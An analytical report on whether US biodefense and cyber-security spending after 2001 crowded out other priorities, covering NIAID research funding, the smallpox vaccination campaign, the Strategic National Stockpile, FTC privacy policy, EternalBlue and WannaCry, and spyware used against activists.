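Scientists need special laboratories to work safely with the most dangerous microbes. The strictest type, biosafety level 4, is for agents such as Ebola, and staff often wear sealed suits with their own air supply. Level 3 is for agents such as the anthrax bacterium when workers might inhale them. Between 2002 and 2004, NIAID funded two national laboratories with level 4 space, in Boston and Galveston, Texas, and nine smaller regional laboratories.

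These laboratories created some risk of their own. *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear* reports that well over 50 level 4 laboratories were open or under construction worldwide, and that each experiment creates an opportunity for accidental infection, theft or sabotage. Mark Wheelis, an expert on biological weapons at the University of California, Davis, accepted a small increase in American capacity but warned in 2005 that building such laboratories all over the country would harm public health more than it helped.

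Accidents have happened at experienced institutions. In 2014, a laboratory at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta sent out anthrax that its staff wrongly believed they had killed, potentially exposing dozens of colleagues. A year later, the Defense Department disclosed that an Army site in Utah had been mailing live anthrax to other laboratories for years. Nobody is known to have fallen ill in either case. These two cases are not enough to determine how much the expansion raised the risk. That would require comparable accident records from before and after 2001.

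The investigation of the anthrax letters pointed to the danger from insiders. In 2010 the FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who worked on anthrax vaccines at the Army's Fort Detrick laboratory in Maryland, had sent the letters alone. Ivins had killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him. A National Research Council panel found in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from, so the case against him also depends on circumstantial evidence that no court has tested.

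If the FBI was right, Ivins, who worked in the American biodefense program, carried out the attack that led to its expansion. The threat frame of 2001 focused attention mainly on outside terrorists, while the response gave many more people access to the kind of material used in the attack. New laws addressed the insider risk by restricting who could handle such microbes. But Ivins had authorized access, and more laboratories mean more people whom the government must trust.

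### Gains for other diseases

But biodefense money also paid for a good deal of research on natural disease. NIAID's biodefense list covered more than 50 organisms, including influenza, drug-resistant tuberculosis, the virus that caused the 2003 SARS outbreak, and common causes of food poisoning. NIAID reported that its spending on *Salmonella* research rose by 270 percent between 2000 and 2004, and on *Shigella* by 560 percent, with much of the increase coming from biodefense. It did not give the starting amounts, so these large percentages could represent small sums.

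The same overlap makes the budget figures harder to interpret. Part of the 39 percent that NIAID classed as biodefense in 2005 paid for research on diseases that the microbiologists considered neglected. NIAID also moved some existing work on anthrax and plague into the biodefense budget, which freed general microbiology money for other subjects. The amount freed was probably small, because NIAID had spent only $42 million on biodefense in 2001.

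Antibiotics are a later example. Resistant infections are a daily problem in hospitals, but companies often struggle to make money from new antibiotics. Fear of attacks and pandemics helped create a federal agency that could fund their development. In 2006 Congress passed a law on preparing for natural outbreaks and accidents as well as attacks, which led to the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA). BARDA helps companies turn promising research into usable drugs and vaccines. *Landscape of Push Funding in Antibiotic Research* reports that BARDA awarded $959 million for antibiotic development from 2010 to 2019.

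*Funding and Organization of US Federal Health Security Programs* (Watson and Watson, 2017) describes a similar broadening across the government. Presidents and Congress, with support from both parties, built programs that dealt with natural epidemics, accidents and attacks together. The research could extend beyond the threat that had first justified it.

Government research funding can also increase private research spending. In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, the economists Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen studied industries in many wealthy countries and individual companies in France. Governments often support industries that are already growing, which could make public funding look more effective than it is. The economists therefore used changes in defense research spending, which depend heavily on military needs and international tensions. They found that a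 10 percent increase in government-funded research led companies in the same industry to raise their own research spending by roughly 5 percent.

Economists also use "crowding out" for the opposite result, in which public spending replaces private spending. The study does not show which subjects the additional private research covered, so research on one disease could still have displaced research on another. It also covers defense research in general, whereas companies have few customers for an anthrax vaccine apart from governments. Congress created Project BioShield partly because companies were reluctant to invest without a guaranteed buyer. The finding supports the view that research budgets can grow, but it does not show how much private money biodefense attracted.

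### NIAID drops biodefense as a priority

For about 25 years, NIAID divided its research into three areas: HIV, biodefense and pandemic preparedness, and all other infectious and immune diseases. In January 2026 its leaders announced that they would replace these with two, infectious disease and immunology. Taubenberger, Powers and Bhattacharya (2026), in *The new vision from the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases*, argued that nobody can accurately predict the next pandemic. They thought NIAID would prepare best by improving care for infections that already make many Americans ill, such as seasonal influenza. They also pointed out that NIAID's earlier work had not prevented the COVID-19 pandemic or spared the United States a very high death rate.

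The 2005 letter had similarly argued for moving money from hypothetical attacks to existing diseases. But the COVID-19 pandemic is weak evidence that preparedness research failed, since NIAID did not set the country's public health policy. Nahid Bhadelia, director of Boston University's Center on Emerging Infectious Diseases, said that earlier NIAID research had helped scientists develop COVID-19 vaccines in record time. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University said that researchers know which groups of viruses are most likely to cause pandemics, even if they cannot predict a particular one. Both spoke to *Nature* for an article that Scientific American published as *Key NIH research institute told to remove references to 'pandemic preparedness'*.

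*Nature* obtained emails telling NIAID staff to remove the words "biodefense" and "pandemic preparedness" from the institute's web pages. Employees said officials would also review existing grants in these areas, which accounted for about a third of NIAID's $6.6 billion budget. Politics probably played a part. Scientific American's *Trump administration ousts top NIH infectious disease leaders* reports that NIH director Jay Bhattacharya called HIV/AIDS, biodefense and pandemic preparedness Fauci's legacy, and that Republicans had attacked Fauci for years over lockdowns and school closures. The biodefense label had brought NIAID a great deal of money after 2001, but by 2026 it made the work easier to single out, including research on natural outbreaks that NIAID had classed as biodefense.

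In September, Democrats in Congress disclosed an agreement that could move some of NIAID's money to the Pentagon. The *Interagency Agreement* of the Department of War, the Defense Department's new name, lets NIH transfer funds to the department to develop drugs, tests and protective equipment against pandemic influenza, emerging diseases and unconventional weapons. House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *Defense Officials Attempt to Raid NIH Funds to Cover Department of Defense* (2026) warned that billions of dollars for research on diseases such as malaria and HIV were at risk. According to CIDRAP's *Lawmakers criticize deal that would send NIH funds to Department of Defense*, Bhattacharya denied that the agreement would take money from research and said that NIAID would lead the work. The agreement's main text does not set an amount to be transferred. It gives NIH the final say on products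 for civilians and the Pentagon the final say on products for troops, so the effect on other research will depend on what the two agencies order.

NIAID's budget request for 2027 does not yet move money from biodefense to common infections. NIAID's *Congressional Justification FY 2027* keeps a separate line for biodefense and emerging diseases, with $1.32 billion for outside research, down 32 percent from $1.95 billion in 2025. HIV research and the line for other infectious and immune diseases would lose the same percentage, so biodefense would keep its 37 percent share of outside research. Research on the common infections that NIAID's leaders want to put first would also lose about a third of its money. Congress may reject these cuts, as it rejected most of those proposed for 2026.

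## Surveys and audits: health departments and the emergency stockpile

Local health departments vaccinate children, track tuberculosis and treat sexually transmitted infections, and after 2001 they also had to prepare for biological attacks. Most of the evidence on crowding out in these departments comes from officials who told researchers what they had put aside, because grant records do not show how nurses and epidemiologists divided their time. The officials complained most about a campaign to vaccinate health workers against smallpox.

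### The smallpox campaign

The World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, and the only known stocks of the virus are in Russia and the United States. On December 13, 2002, President George W. Bush said that hostile governments might have it too, although he had no information that an attack was imminent. He announced a vaccination program that would begin with about 500,000 health workers in 30 days, then add up to 10 million more people, including police and firefighters. *The Smallpox Vaccination Program* (2005), by an Institute of Medicine committee that advised the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on the campaign, describes its history. CDC's outside advisers on vaccines had favored a much smaller effort, and their chairman had suggested vaccinating no more than 20,000 people.

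The federal government supplied the vaccine free, but state and local departments had to administer it. The vaccine contains a live virus, related to smallpox, that can spread from the vaccination site and harm people with eczema or weak immune systems. Local staff had to learn an unfamiliar technique, screen volunteers and their households, run the clinics and check for side effects. CDC put the cost at $10 to $15 per person, but associations of state and local health officials later estimated averages of $265 and $204.

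Many hospitals and health workers refused to take part. Some feared infecting patients, and at first nobody had promised compensation for people injured by the vaccine. Fewer people volunteered after doctors reported heart inflammation among the vaccinated in early 2003. By the end of July 2004, the campaign had vaccinated 39,579 civilians, about 8 percent of the first target.

At the averages estimated by the health officials' associations, those vaccinations cost between $8 million and $10.5 million, or about 1 percent of the $918 million that CDC gave states and cities for bioterrorism preparedness in 2002. The averages may leave out some of the planning for a campaign more than ten times as large. Still, the small share suggests that trained staff were harder to find than money. A department can't quickly hire another tuberculosis nurse, even if the federal government eventually pays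 for one. The campaign received an extra $100 million in federal money only in May 2003, and one local official told a House committee that her agency had by then "cut other commitments".

### What local officials reported

The National Association of County and City Health Officials (NACCHO) surveyed local agencies before anyone had received the vaccine. According to *Local agencies say smallpox vaccinations hurting other efforts* (2003), 79 percent of the 539 agencies that answered the question said smallpox work had hurt their other preparations for bioterrorism. About half of all surveyed agencies said preparing for bioterrorism had taken away from their other health programs, while a third said it had helped those programs.

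NACCHO's director, Patrick Libbey, gave the Senate lower percentages, reported in Infection Control Today's *NACCHO official says unfunded smallpox vaccination program hurts readiness*. Scherr gives a third set in *Terror Fears Bring New Health Funding*.

| Account of the survey | Agencies counted | Harm to other bioterrorism work | Harm to routine health services | Help to routine health services |
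|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Local agencies say smallpox vaccinations hurting other efforts* | 539 for the first question | 79% | about half | one-third |
| Infection Control Today | 718 | more than 58% | 35% | not stated |
| Scherr | not stated | not stated | 53% | 37% |

The first two rows probably describe the same answers. Seventy-nine percent of 539 is about 426 agencies, and 426 is 59 percent of 718, so Libbey's total seems to include agencies that skipped the question. Scherr's figures may come from the same survey or a later one, but they are too similar and too loosely described to count as independent confirmation.

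Press accounts made the cuts sound more widespread than the survey had found. The Advocate's *HIV/AIDS budgets cut to fund smallpox vaccinations*, citing the *Washington Post*, reported that about half of 539 departments had cut services. A department can feel that smallpox work has hurt its other programs without canceling any of them. Libbey told the Senate that departments in 182 jurisdictions, a quarter of the 718 agencies that responded, had deferred, delayed or canceled services such as childhood immunization clinics. NACCHO represented nearly 3,000 agencies, so the cuts would have affected about 6 percent of them even if no agency outside the survey had cut anything.

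Libbey was also asking the senators for money. He could cite reports of harm as evidence that departments needed more of it, and reports of help as evidence that they had used the earlier grants well. Agencies with complaints may also have been more likely to respond.

Details from individual departments are harder to dismiss. In Onondaga County, New York, the health commissioner told Scherr that preparedness had cost $485,635 more than the county's $458,000 grant, and that the county had made up the difference by shortchanging programs for tuberculosis, cancer and high-risk pregnancies. McLean County, Illinois, lost much less. Its health director estimated that preparedness took about 40 hours of staff time a month, roughly a quarter of one full-time job, from work on tuberculosis and sexually transmitted disease. Seattle's health director said he would have responded faster to a syphilis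 outbreak if his infectious disease staff had not been working on smallpox.

In Berkeley, California, a volunteer health commissioner worried that the preparations had taken staff time from poor neighborhoods. Poki Namkung, who ran the health department, disagreed, saying "We haven't cut back on anything." She called the grants the first significant money the department had received to rebuild public health. She was using them to improve communication with hospitals, which would also help during outbreaks of food poisoning or meningitis.

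### Smallpox and the state budget crisis

*Has Bioterrorism Preparedness Improved Public Health?* (Staiti, Katz and Hoadley, 2003), based on visits to 12 communities in 2002 and 2003, found milder effects than NACCHO's survey suggests. It reported stronger health departments and better coordination with other agencies, along with "modest" harm from diverted staff and delayed programs. Concern about smallpox grew as the visits went on. The study is better evidence than a survey by an association seeking money, because the researchers chose the communities to represent the country and had no stake in defending health departments. However, they published while the smallpox campaign was still under way, so they could not measure its full effect.

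For *Emergency Preparedness, Bioterrorism, and the States* (2004), the historians Gerald Markowitz and David Rosner interviewed state and local officials about the two years after the attacks. A California official recalled that the smallpox campaign had pulled people from the immunization program and from broader work on bioterrorism. A Nashville official said that programs against tuberculosis and syphilis had to redirect staff, in part because bioterrorism money had gone into equipment instead of people.

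But many states also had budget crises. Massachusetts cut some AIDS programs by 35 to 40 percent and almost eliminated its tobacco control program, and a state senator blamed the deficit. Those programs might have lost as much money without the anthrax attacks. When a department lost staff to both budget cuts and smallpox work in the same months, its director could not easily tell how much harm each had done.

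Federal grants could still affect which programs a state cut. The Texas legislature was considering a 12 percent cut, which threatened the state's hepatitis work and cancer registry but not its federally funded bioterrorism program. Arizona's health director complained that she could not use federal bioterrorism money for other services at risk. Restricting the money this way left fewer programs to absorb the deficits, although it did not cause them.

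Crowding out was more direct in Wisconsin. Facing a deficit of more than $1 billion, legislators saw the federal grants as a reason to spend less on public health, according to John Chapin, a senior state health official. If he was right, grants meant to strengthen the health department partly replaced state money. Trust for America's Health, an advocacy group, found that about two-thirds of states had made cuts that partly offset $940 million in federal spending, according to Relias Media's *States unprepared for bioterrorism response*. The group's figures do not show how many of those states would have made the same cuts without the grants.

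Smallpox also crowded out preparation for other attacks. GAO's *HHS Bioterrorism Preparedness Programs* (2004) reported that no state had met all of CDC's requirements for its 2002 grant. Few had finished a statewide response plan, which CDC wanted to cover natural outbreaks as well as bioterrorism. State and local officials attributed the delays mainly to the redirection of resources to smallpox, budget deficits that made it hard to add staff, and their own slow contracting and hiring. They had an incentive to blame the federal smallpox campaign for the missed deadline, but their account is more credible because they also admitted their own delays.

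Pandemic influenza was getting little attention at the time. *Influenza Pandemic Preparedness*, by Gensheimer, Meltzer and colleagues (2003), cited an estimate that the next pandemic could kill between 89,000 and 207,000 Americans, matching or exceeding many published estimates for a bioterrorist attack. Yet Trust for America's Health found that only a quarter of states had a plan for one. Attention grew after a dangerous bird flu spread through Asia. States eventually received $550 million for pandemic planning, according to *Pandemic Influenza Planning, United States, 1978–2008*.

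The smallpox work proved useful within months. In May and June 2003, imported rodents infected pet prairie dogs with monkeypox, a related disease, and 71 confirmed or suspected human cases followed in six states. Health agencies told the Institute of Medicine that the campaign had taught doctors about such viruses and left trained vaccinators and vaccine close at hand. Thirty people received the smallpox vaccine as protection. But CDC did not learn of the outbreak for 13 days, a delay that could have been deadly in a smallpox outbreak. The delay apparently occurred because local experts first tried to identify the virus themselves.

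### How the stockpile chooses what to buy

The Strategic National Stockpile is a federal store of drugs, vaccines and equipment for emergencies. According to *Public Health Emergency Preparedness After COVID‐19*, President Bill Clinton reportedly read a novel about bioterrorism in 1998 and pushed for better defenses, including stockpiled medicines and planning for an influenza pandemic. The government created the stockpile the next year for chemical and biological attacks. Congress later expanded its purpose to include other public health emergencies, and officials have used it during hurricanes and outbreaks of influenza and Ebola.

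The stockpile's purchases changed less than its purpose. The Department of Health and Human Services committed $4.8 billion to products for the stockpile from fiscal year 2015 to 2021, excluding emergency Covid-19 money. GAO calculated in *Public Health Preparedness* (2022) that nearly $3.5 billion of this, about three-quarters, went to products for anthrax and smallpox. About $6 million, or 0.1 percent, went to protective equipment such as masks and gowns. The anthrax total includes some drugs that also treat plague and tularemia, another bacterial disease.

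For purchases through 2019, officials considered more than how much a threat frightened them. Experts from several agencies ranked each product by how critical it was in an emergency, whether it could be used against other threats, how well it worked, how easily the stockpile could maintain it, and how readily people could use it. They also recommended a quantity, based on scenarios such as the number of people who would need treatment. Stockpile officials then adjusted the recommendations to fit the budget they expected about three years later.

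A process like this can still favor the threats that officials have worked on longest. The scenarios begin with agents that the Department of Homeland Security considers a danger to national security. Officials also told GAO that several products already existed for anthrax and smallpox, whereas there was often less to buy for other threats. Earlier research spending had helped create this difference. About two-thirds of the $4.8 billion went to products that BARDA, the federal agency that funds drug and vaccine development, had supported, and most of that money bought products for anthrax and smallpox.

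Because stockpiled products expire, maintaining a stockpile is a permanent expense. One anthrax vaccine lasts four years. To keep $400 million worth of a product with that shelf life, a government would have to spend an average of $100 million a year on replacements, even if the threat never changed. A smallpox pill in the stockpile lasts seven years, so the same value of stock would cost less per year to replace. Testing can sometimes extend expiry dates, but only for a while.

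The government finds it harder to stop buying products that have few other customers. The experts' 2016 review listed five products that the government should keep buying, partly to keep their production lines open. Four were for anthrax or smallpox, and all four came from one manufacturer, which sold them mainly to the US government. These four cost $1.7 billion between 2015 and 2021, more than a third of all purchases. If the government stopped ordering for a few years to buy masks instead, there might be nobody able to make the vaccine when it wanted more.

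In 2017, the department began reorganizing the group that carried out the expert reviews, and no one prepared a review in 2017, 2018 or 2019, although the law required one each year. Partly because there were no new reviews, officials relied largely on the 2016 recommendations for purchases from 2020 to 2022 and concentrated on replacing products that were about to expire.

GAO found that by July 2021 the stockpile still lacked the recommended quantity of most products. Officials told the auditors that the large share of the budget committed to anthrax and smallpox limited what else they could buy. That is fairly direct testimony that the two diseases crowded out other purchases, though the officials also wanted a larger budget. Congress usually gave the stockpile about as much as the president requested, but officials said the requests did not always reflect its full needs. The department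 estimated that the stockpile needed $1.8 billion in 2022 to maintain its stock and take over products that BARDA had supported, but it received $845 million.

It is less clear what would have happened over a longer period without the fear of biological attack. That fear led to the creation of the stockpile, so without it there might have been no federal store to which officials could add masks. But once the stockpile existed and its annual budget was roughly fixed, spending on anthrax vaccine left officials less money for everything else.

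### The anthrax vaccine maker and the masks

In March 2021, a *New York Times* investigation examined Emergent BioSolutions, a Maryland company that sells anthrax vaccines to the government. Becker's Hospital Review's *US to audit Strategic National Stockpile after New York Times investigation* (2021) reports the finding that nearly half of the stockpile's annual budget over the previous decade had gone to Emergent's anthrax vaccines, while masks and other pandemic supplies repeatedly lost out. Both that article and Buntz's *Amid controversy, Biden cancels Emergent Biosolutions visit* (2021) report that the company had lobbied the government to buy its vaccine. The White House canceled the president's planned visit to an Emergent plant and announced an audit of the stockpile.

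The newspaper's figure and GAO's are not directly comparable because GAO counted products for both anthrax and smallpox, included purchases from other federal funds, and covered different years. Both figures show that a large part of the money went to a few products, but not whether lobbying caused this. Officials had other reasons to keep a sole supplier in business, and the experts had recommended doing so.

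Most of the masks and other protective equipment in the stockpile before Covid-19 had been bought during the 2009 influenza pandemic. From 2015 to 2019, the government placed no order of $1 million or more for such equipment and spent about $33 million on ventilators. The table compares what the stockpile held just before the pandemic with what it held two years later and with officials' estimate, made during the emergency, of a 90-day supply.

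| Item | December 2019 | February 2022 | 90-day goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| N95 respirators | 12.6 million | 626 million | 300 million |
| Surgical or procedural masks | 30.8 million | 412 million | 400 million |
| Gloves | 16.9 million | 4.3 billion | 4.5 billion |
| Gowns or coveralls | 4.8 million | 79 million | 265 million |
| Ventilators | 19,000 | 158,000 | 168,000 |

In December 2019 the stockpile had about 4 percent of the N95 respirators (close-fitting masks that filter out fine particles) that officials later wanted for a 90-day supply. At an assumed pre-pandemic price of $1 each, the missing 287 million would have cost about 8 percent of what the government spent on anthrax and smallpox products between 2015 and 2021. Storage and replacement would have added to that, but a modest shift in purchases could have made a large difference to hospitals in the spring of 2020.

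Officials replied that they had never designed the stockpile to supply every state through a long national emergency. This explains why it ran short, but critics also object to that limited purpose. An influenza pandemic was a familiar danger, and the 2009 pandemic had already shown that the country might need masks everywhere at once. However, officials set the 90-day goals only after Covid-19 had begun, so earlier officials could not have ignored them.

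### What Covid-19 did and did not test

The stockpile's supply of protective equipment proved inadequate during the pandemic. That failure may be a reason to want a different mix of purchases, but it does not prove that buying anthrax vaccine was a waste, because the pandemic did not test the vaccine. The stockpile's own reviews offered little help in judging the balance of purchases. GAO found that the 2020 and 2021 reviews did not rank proposed purchases by risk or estimate the cost of filling the gaps.

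Spending on smallpox helped with another disease. When monkeypox, now called mpox, spread in the United States in 2022, officials sent out smallpox vaccine from the stockpile. The laboratory money of the early 2000s had wider uses too. *Giants on Clay Feet* reports that many of the country's roughly 2,000 public health laboratories bought equipment, hired staff and improved their genetic testing, though the surge in spending was brief.

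The government hired Emergent to make two Covid-19 vaccines even though the company had never won approval to mass-produce anything at its main Baltimore plant, the NZ Herald reported. Democratic staff of the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis and another House committee later found that nearly 400 million doses were wasted because of Emergent's poor quality control. Years of anthrax contracts had kept the company in business without preparing it to produce other vaccines on that scale.

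The stockpile also received new money for Covid-19, so it did not have to divide its old budget. In 2020 and 2021 the government committed $6.1 billion in relief funds to supplies for the stockpile, including about $5.5 billion for protective equipment and ventilators. By March 2022 the stockpile held 20 of the 21 medicines that officials wanted for patients with Covid-19, up from 8 before the pandemic. But its testing supplies had nearly run out again. It had 740,000 nasal swabs, compared with 18 million in October 2020 and a goal of 54 million.

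The department has since changed how it reviews the stockpile. According to GAO, the reviews the department sent Congress in 2023 and 2024 rank threats and products, compare stocks with recommended quantities, and explain what current funding can buy. In June 2024, the department also adopted procedures requiring officials to give products equal consideration whether or not BARDA had helped develop them. The public can't fully check the stockpile's balance because officials treat many of the recommended quantities as sensitive.

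Pandemic purchases may limit the stockpile's future choices, as anthrax vaccine purchases did before the pandemic. Ventilators need servicing every year or two even when unused. In 2022 officials expected a contract to store, maintain and deploy them to cost $111 million a year, about 13 percent of the stockpile's regular budget. Masks and gloves expire, and at that time the stockpile had no legal authority to sell them to hospitals before they did.

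## Case histories: cyber policy as national security

Cyber policy is harder to audit than biodefense because the US government keeps secret much of its spending on hacking and much of the evidence behind its warnings. Critics therefore rely on histories and public documents to argue that treating computer security as national security crowded out privacy law, the protection of ordinary people's computers, and help for victims with little money or influence.

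### One word for many dangers

Most trouble online is crime. Schneier (2010), in *Threat of "Cyberwar" Has Been Hugely Hyped*, ranked fraud and extortion far ahead of espionage, hacking without a profit motive, and political protest. Yet journalists and officials had called many of these "cyberwar". In 2007, after Estonia's government removed a World War II memorial, angry ethnic Russians flooded Estonian websites with requests until they stopped working. Commentators called this the first war in cyberspace, but Schneier compared it to an army invading a country and then standing in line at the motor vehicle office so that nobody could renew a license.

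In *The Political Effects of Conflating Separate Meanings of "Cybersecurity"*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union, Stanley (2012) explained why mixing different threats under one word is persuasive. Everyday computer crime is real but does not threaten the nation. An attack that burst dams or released clouds of poison gas would, but none had happened by 2012. Calling both "cybersecurity" makes them seem like a single problem that is real and terrifying.

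In *Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen School*, Hansen and Nissenbaum (2009) traced this language to a 1991 report by a board of American computing experts, which warned that a future terrorist might do "more damage with a keyboard than with a bomb". They described cyber security as computer security plus securitization. People who warned of nuclear war could point to Hiroshima, but no cyberattack had caused a comparable disaster, so politicians spoke of an "electronic Pearl Harbor". Politicians also made imagined disasters more believable by connecting them to viruses, credit card fraud and other everyday problems.

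In 1998, Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde dismissed cyber security as an attempted securitization with little effect on other security issues. By 2009, Hansen and Nissenbaum thought the attempt had clearly succeeded. Cyber security had a prominent place in the Department of Homeland Security, and NATO had backed a cyber defense center in Estonia.

Lawson's *Beyond Cyber-Doom* recounts how the supposed enemy in cyberspace kept changing. American experts worried mainly about foreign spies in the 1980s and terrorists in the 1990s. Their concern moved to hostile states early in George W. Bush's presidency, back to terrorists after September 11, and to states again, including Iraq, before the 2003 invasion. These changes followed Washington's wider fears so closely that evidence from computer networks probably wasn't their only cause.

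*Loving the Cyber Bomb?* (Brito and Watkins, 2011) compared warnings about cyberattacks to the claims about Iraqi weapons before the Iraq War. Brito and Watkins checked the evidence in *Cyber War*, a 2010 bestseller by Richard Clarke, a former White House adviser, and Robert Knake. Clarke and Knake wrote that a hostile country could carry out a cyberattack in fifteen minutes that would kill several thousand Americans. They suggested that a computer worm had contributed to the 2003 blackout in the northeastern United States and that hackers had caused a 2007 blackout in Brazil. But an official investigation had found that malicious software played no part in the 2003 blackout, and three Brazilian investigations had blamed the 2007 blackout on soot and dust.

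Another popular statistic was that outsiders "probed" Pentagon computers hundreds of thousands of times a day. Brito and Watkins pointed out that a probe is like trying a doorknob to see if it is locked. They worked at the Mercatus Center, a think tank that generally opposes regulation, and were arguing against new rules for Internet companies. Their corrections about the blackouts still hold up because they rest on public investigations.

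Exaggerating one danger does not by itself crowd out others. Schneier's argument comes closer to describing crowding out, because he claimed that talk of war was helping the military and the National Security Agency (NSA) win control of cybersecurity from civilian agencies. But he also observed that young hackers and cyber-warriors use the same tactics, so defenses against crime also protect against larger attacks. A power company that repairs its software is safer from both. This suggests looking for crowding out where the needs of the military and intelligence agencies conflict with everyone else's.

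### Privacy law after September 11

In May 2000 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, asked Congress for a law on online privacy. *Privacy Online* (2000) recommended requiring commercial websites to tell people what information they collect, offer choices about its use, let people see it, and keep it secure. Only 20 percent of the busiest sites did all four, according to the FTC. On October 4, 2001, three weeks after the September 11 attacks, the commission's new chairman, Timothy Muris, said it was too soon for such a law.

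Muris (2001), in *Remarks at The Privacy 2001 Conference*, gave reasons other than terrorism for not supporting new online privacy legislation, although the timing suggests that terrorism crowded out privacy. He said a recent law requiring banks to explain their privacy policies had produced "a blizzard of barely comprehensible privacy notices". He saw little sense in regulating websites more strictly than shops that collected the same information on paper. He also wanted better estimates of what legislation would cost, now that the Internet was growing more slowly, and thought the FTC could do a great deal by enforcing existing laws. He called national security enormously important but outside the FTC's job.

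Evidence beyond Muris's own word supports his account. He had spent the four months before the speech preparing his privacy plan, so most of the work came before the attacks. The FTC had also been divided from the start, issuing the 2000 report by a vote of 3 to 2. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Orson Swindle in Privacy Online*, Swindle called the report "embarrassingly flawed". A new president had since put a free-market advocate in charge. Sheila Anthony, a member of the 2000 majority, objected on the day of the speech. In *Statement of Commissioner Sheila Anthony on the Commissions Privacy Agenda* (2001), she supported more enforcement but argued that Muris had not made the case for dropping the request.

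The attacks may have mattered more in Congress. At a May 2000 hearing, most members of the Senate Commerce Committee seemed interested in at least setting standards for privacy notices, according to FindLaw's *FTC Reverses Course, Recommends Comprehensive Privacy Legislation; Senate Committee Expresses Interest*. CBS News was less sure that Congress was serious. In early 2001, months before the attacks, eWeek's *Congress Takes a More Thoughtful Turn On Privacy Law* described lawmakers as in less of a hurry under a president who disliked regulation.

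After the attacks, any remaining urgency seems to have disappeared. Peter Swire, formerly the Clinton White House's privacy adviser, later recalled a meeting of privacy and civil liberties experts a few days after September 11. By his account, everyone there understood that security now came first and that privacy had become "a policy afterthought at best". eWeek's report on Muris's speech mentioned both his free-market views and Congress's turn to national security.

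The change of administration therefore explains most of the FTC's reversal, while the attacks probably made it easier for Congress to do nothing. Even that effect is uncertain, because Congress passed no general consumer privacy law in the following 20 years, including long periods when terrorism no longer dominated politics.

Muris announced a 50 percent increase in the FTC's privacy resources and proposed a national list of people whom telemarketers may not call. Eight months later the FTC was still describing privacy as a top priority. Consumers gained enforcement but lost a possible law, and a study of budgets alone would have shown only the gain.

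The September 11 attacks had a much clearer effect on privacy from the government. In October 2001 Congress passed the Patriot Act, which gave investigators wider access to electronic communications. Its supporters openly justified the law as a response to the threat of terrorism.

### The flaw behind WannaCry

Intelligence agencies sometimes have a reason to leave the public's computers vulnerable, and a larger budget can't change that. If an agency discovers a flaw that a software company does not know about, it can use the flaw to break into a target's computer. But if it tells the company, everyone who installs the repair becomes safer, including the target.

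The NSA found such a flaw in Microsoft Windows and built a tool, EternalBlue, to exploit it. *The Washington Post* reported that the agency used the tool for more than five years. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue. A month later, attackers used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded payment to release them. WannaCry hit hundreds of thousands of computers in 150 countries and disrupted hospitals across Britain. Victims paid only about $150,000, but one estimate put the damage at around $4 billion. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. A private malware analyst found the hidden switch that stopped WannaCry.

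The NSA's secrecy delayed the patch by years, but it is unclear how much of WannaCry's damage resulted from the delay. Microsoft issued a patch in March 2017, so users of current versions of Windows had about two months to install it before WannaCry appeared. Britain's National Audit Office found that the infected health service organizations either had not installed the patch or were using versions of Windows that Microsoft no longer supported. If the NSA had disclosed the flaw years earlier, many more people would have installed the patch or replaced their computers by 2017. Some organizations would still have been vulnerable because they neglected patches in general.

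WannaCry is good evidence that espionage can conflict with the safety of ordinary users. It is weaker evidence against the cyberwar frame, because governments stole secrets long before anyone spoke of cyberwar, and the NSA would have wanted EternalBlue without that frame. Former officials told the *Post* that the tool had produced very valuable intelligence, but outsiders cannot weigh that intelligence against the harm to hospitals. The government has a formal process for deciding which flaws to disclose, but the agencies that exploit those flaws take part in the decision.

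Spending figures might show whether offense usually wins such conflicts, but the best-known figure is hard to interpret. In 2017 senior intelligence officials told Reuters that about 90 percent of federal spending on cyber programs went to offense, including eavesdropping. President Barack Obama's last budget requested $19 billion for cybersecurity, most of it for defense. If $19 billion were a tenth of the total, offense would have cost $171 billion, more than twice the US intelligence budget of about $73 billion. The officials must have meant a narrower set of programs, perhaps those of the intelligence agencies, whose main job is spying.

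Some recent decisions also favored offense. A July 2025 budget law provided $1 billion for offensive cyber operations in the Pacific region. That year, about a third of the staff left the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency that helps companies and local governments protect their networks. But the departures from CISA did not fund the offensive operations. Donald Trump had been at odds with the agency since 2020, when its director rejected his claims of election fraud, and his administration was cutting many civilian agencies.

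### Victims without money or rank

On October 1, 2018, Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, reported that someone had infected the phone of Omar Abdulaziz with Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group. Abdulaziz was a Saudi student in Canada who mocked his government on YouTube. He had been working with the journalist Jamal Khashoggi, whom Saudi agents murdered in Istanbul the next day. A government had used an expensive weapon against a student, which did not fit the usual picture of cyber conflict, in which weak attackers threaten a powerful country's electricity grid.

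In *A tale of two cybers*, Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay asked why attacks on civil society groups get so little attention. Much of what scholars and officials know about hacking comes from free reports by security companies, which publish them partly as advertising. A company impresses potential customers by exposing a famous attacker, an important victim or a new technique. Attacks on activists and small charities are less useful as advertising because these groups can rarely afford the company's services, and attackers can often break into their accounts with cheap, familiar techniques.

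The researchers collected 629 company reports and 71 from independent research centers, published between 2009 and 2018. Only 82 of the company reports (13 percent) discussed an attack on civil society, a category that includes activists, journalists and charities, and 22 made such an attack their main subject. Eight tracked the use of commercial spyware against particular targets, although Citizen Lab had found signs of such spyware in 51 countries by 2018, up from 12 in 2012.

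These counts alone do not prove neglect, because nobody knows what share of all attacks are aimed at civil society. If the true share were 10 percent, covering them in 13 percent of reports would overrepresent them. Better evidence comes from APT28, a hacking group that American prosecutors have linked to Russian military intelligence. The security company SecureWorks found that 36 percent of the targets in one of the group's 2016 campaigns belonged to civil society, second only to military targets at 41 percent. Yet only 15 of the 57 company reports on APT28 mentioned civil society, and only two gave it priority. Shares of targets and shares of reports are different measures, but a reader of the company reports would have had little idea that activists and journalists were among the group's main targets.

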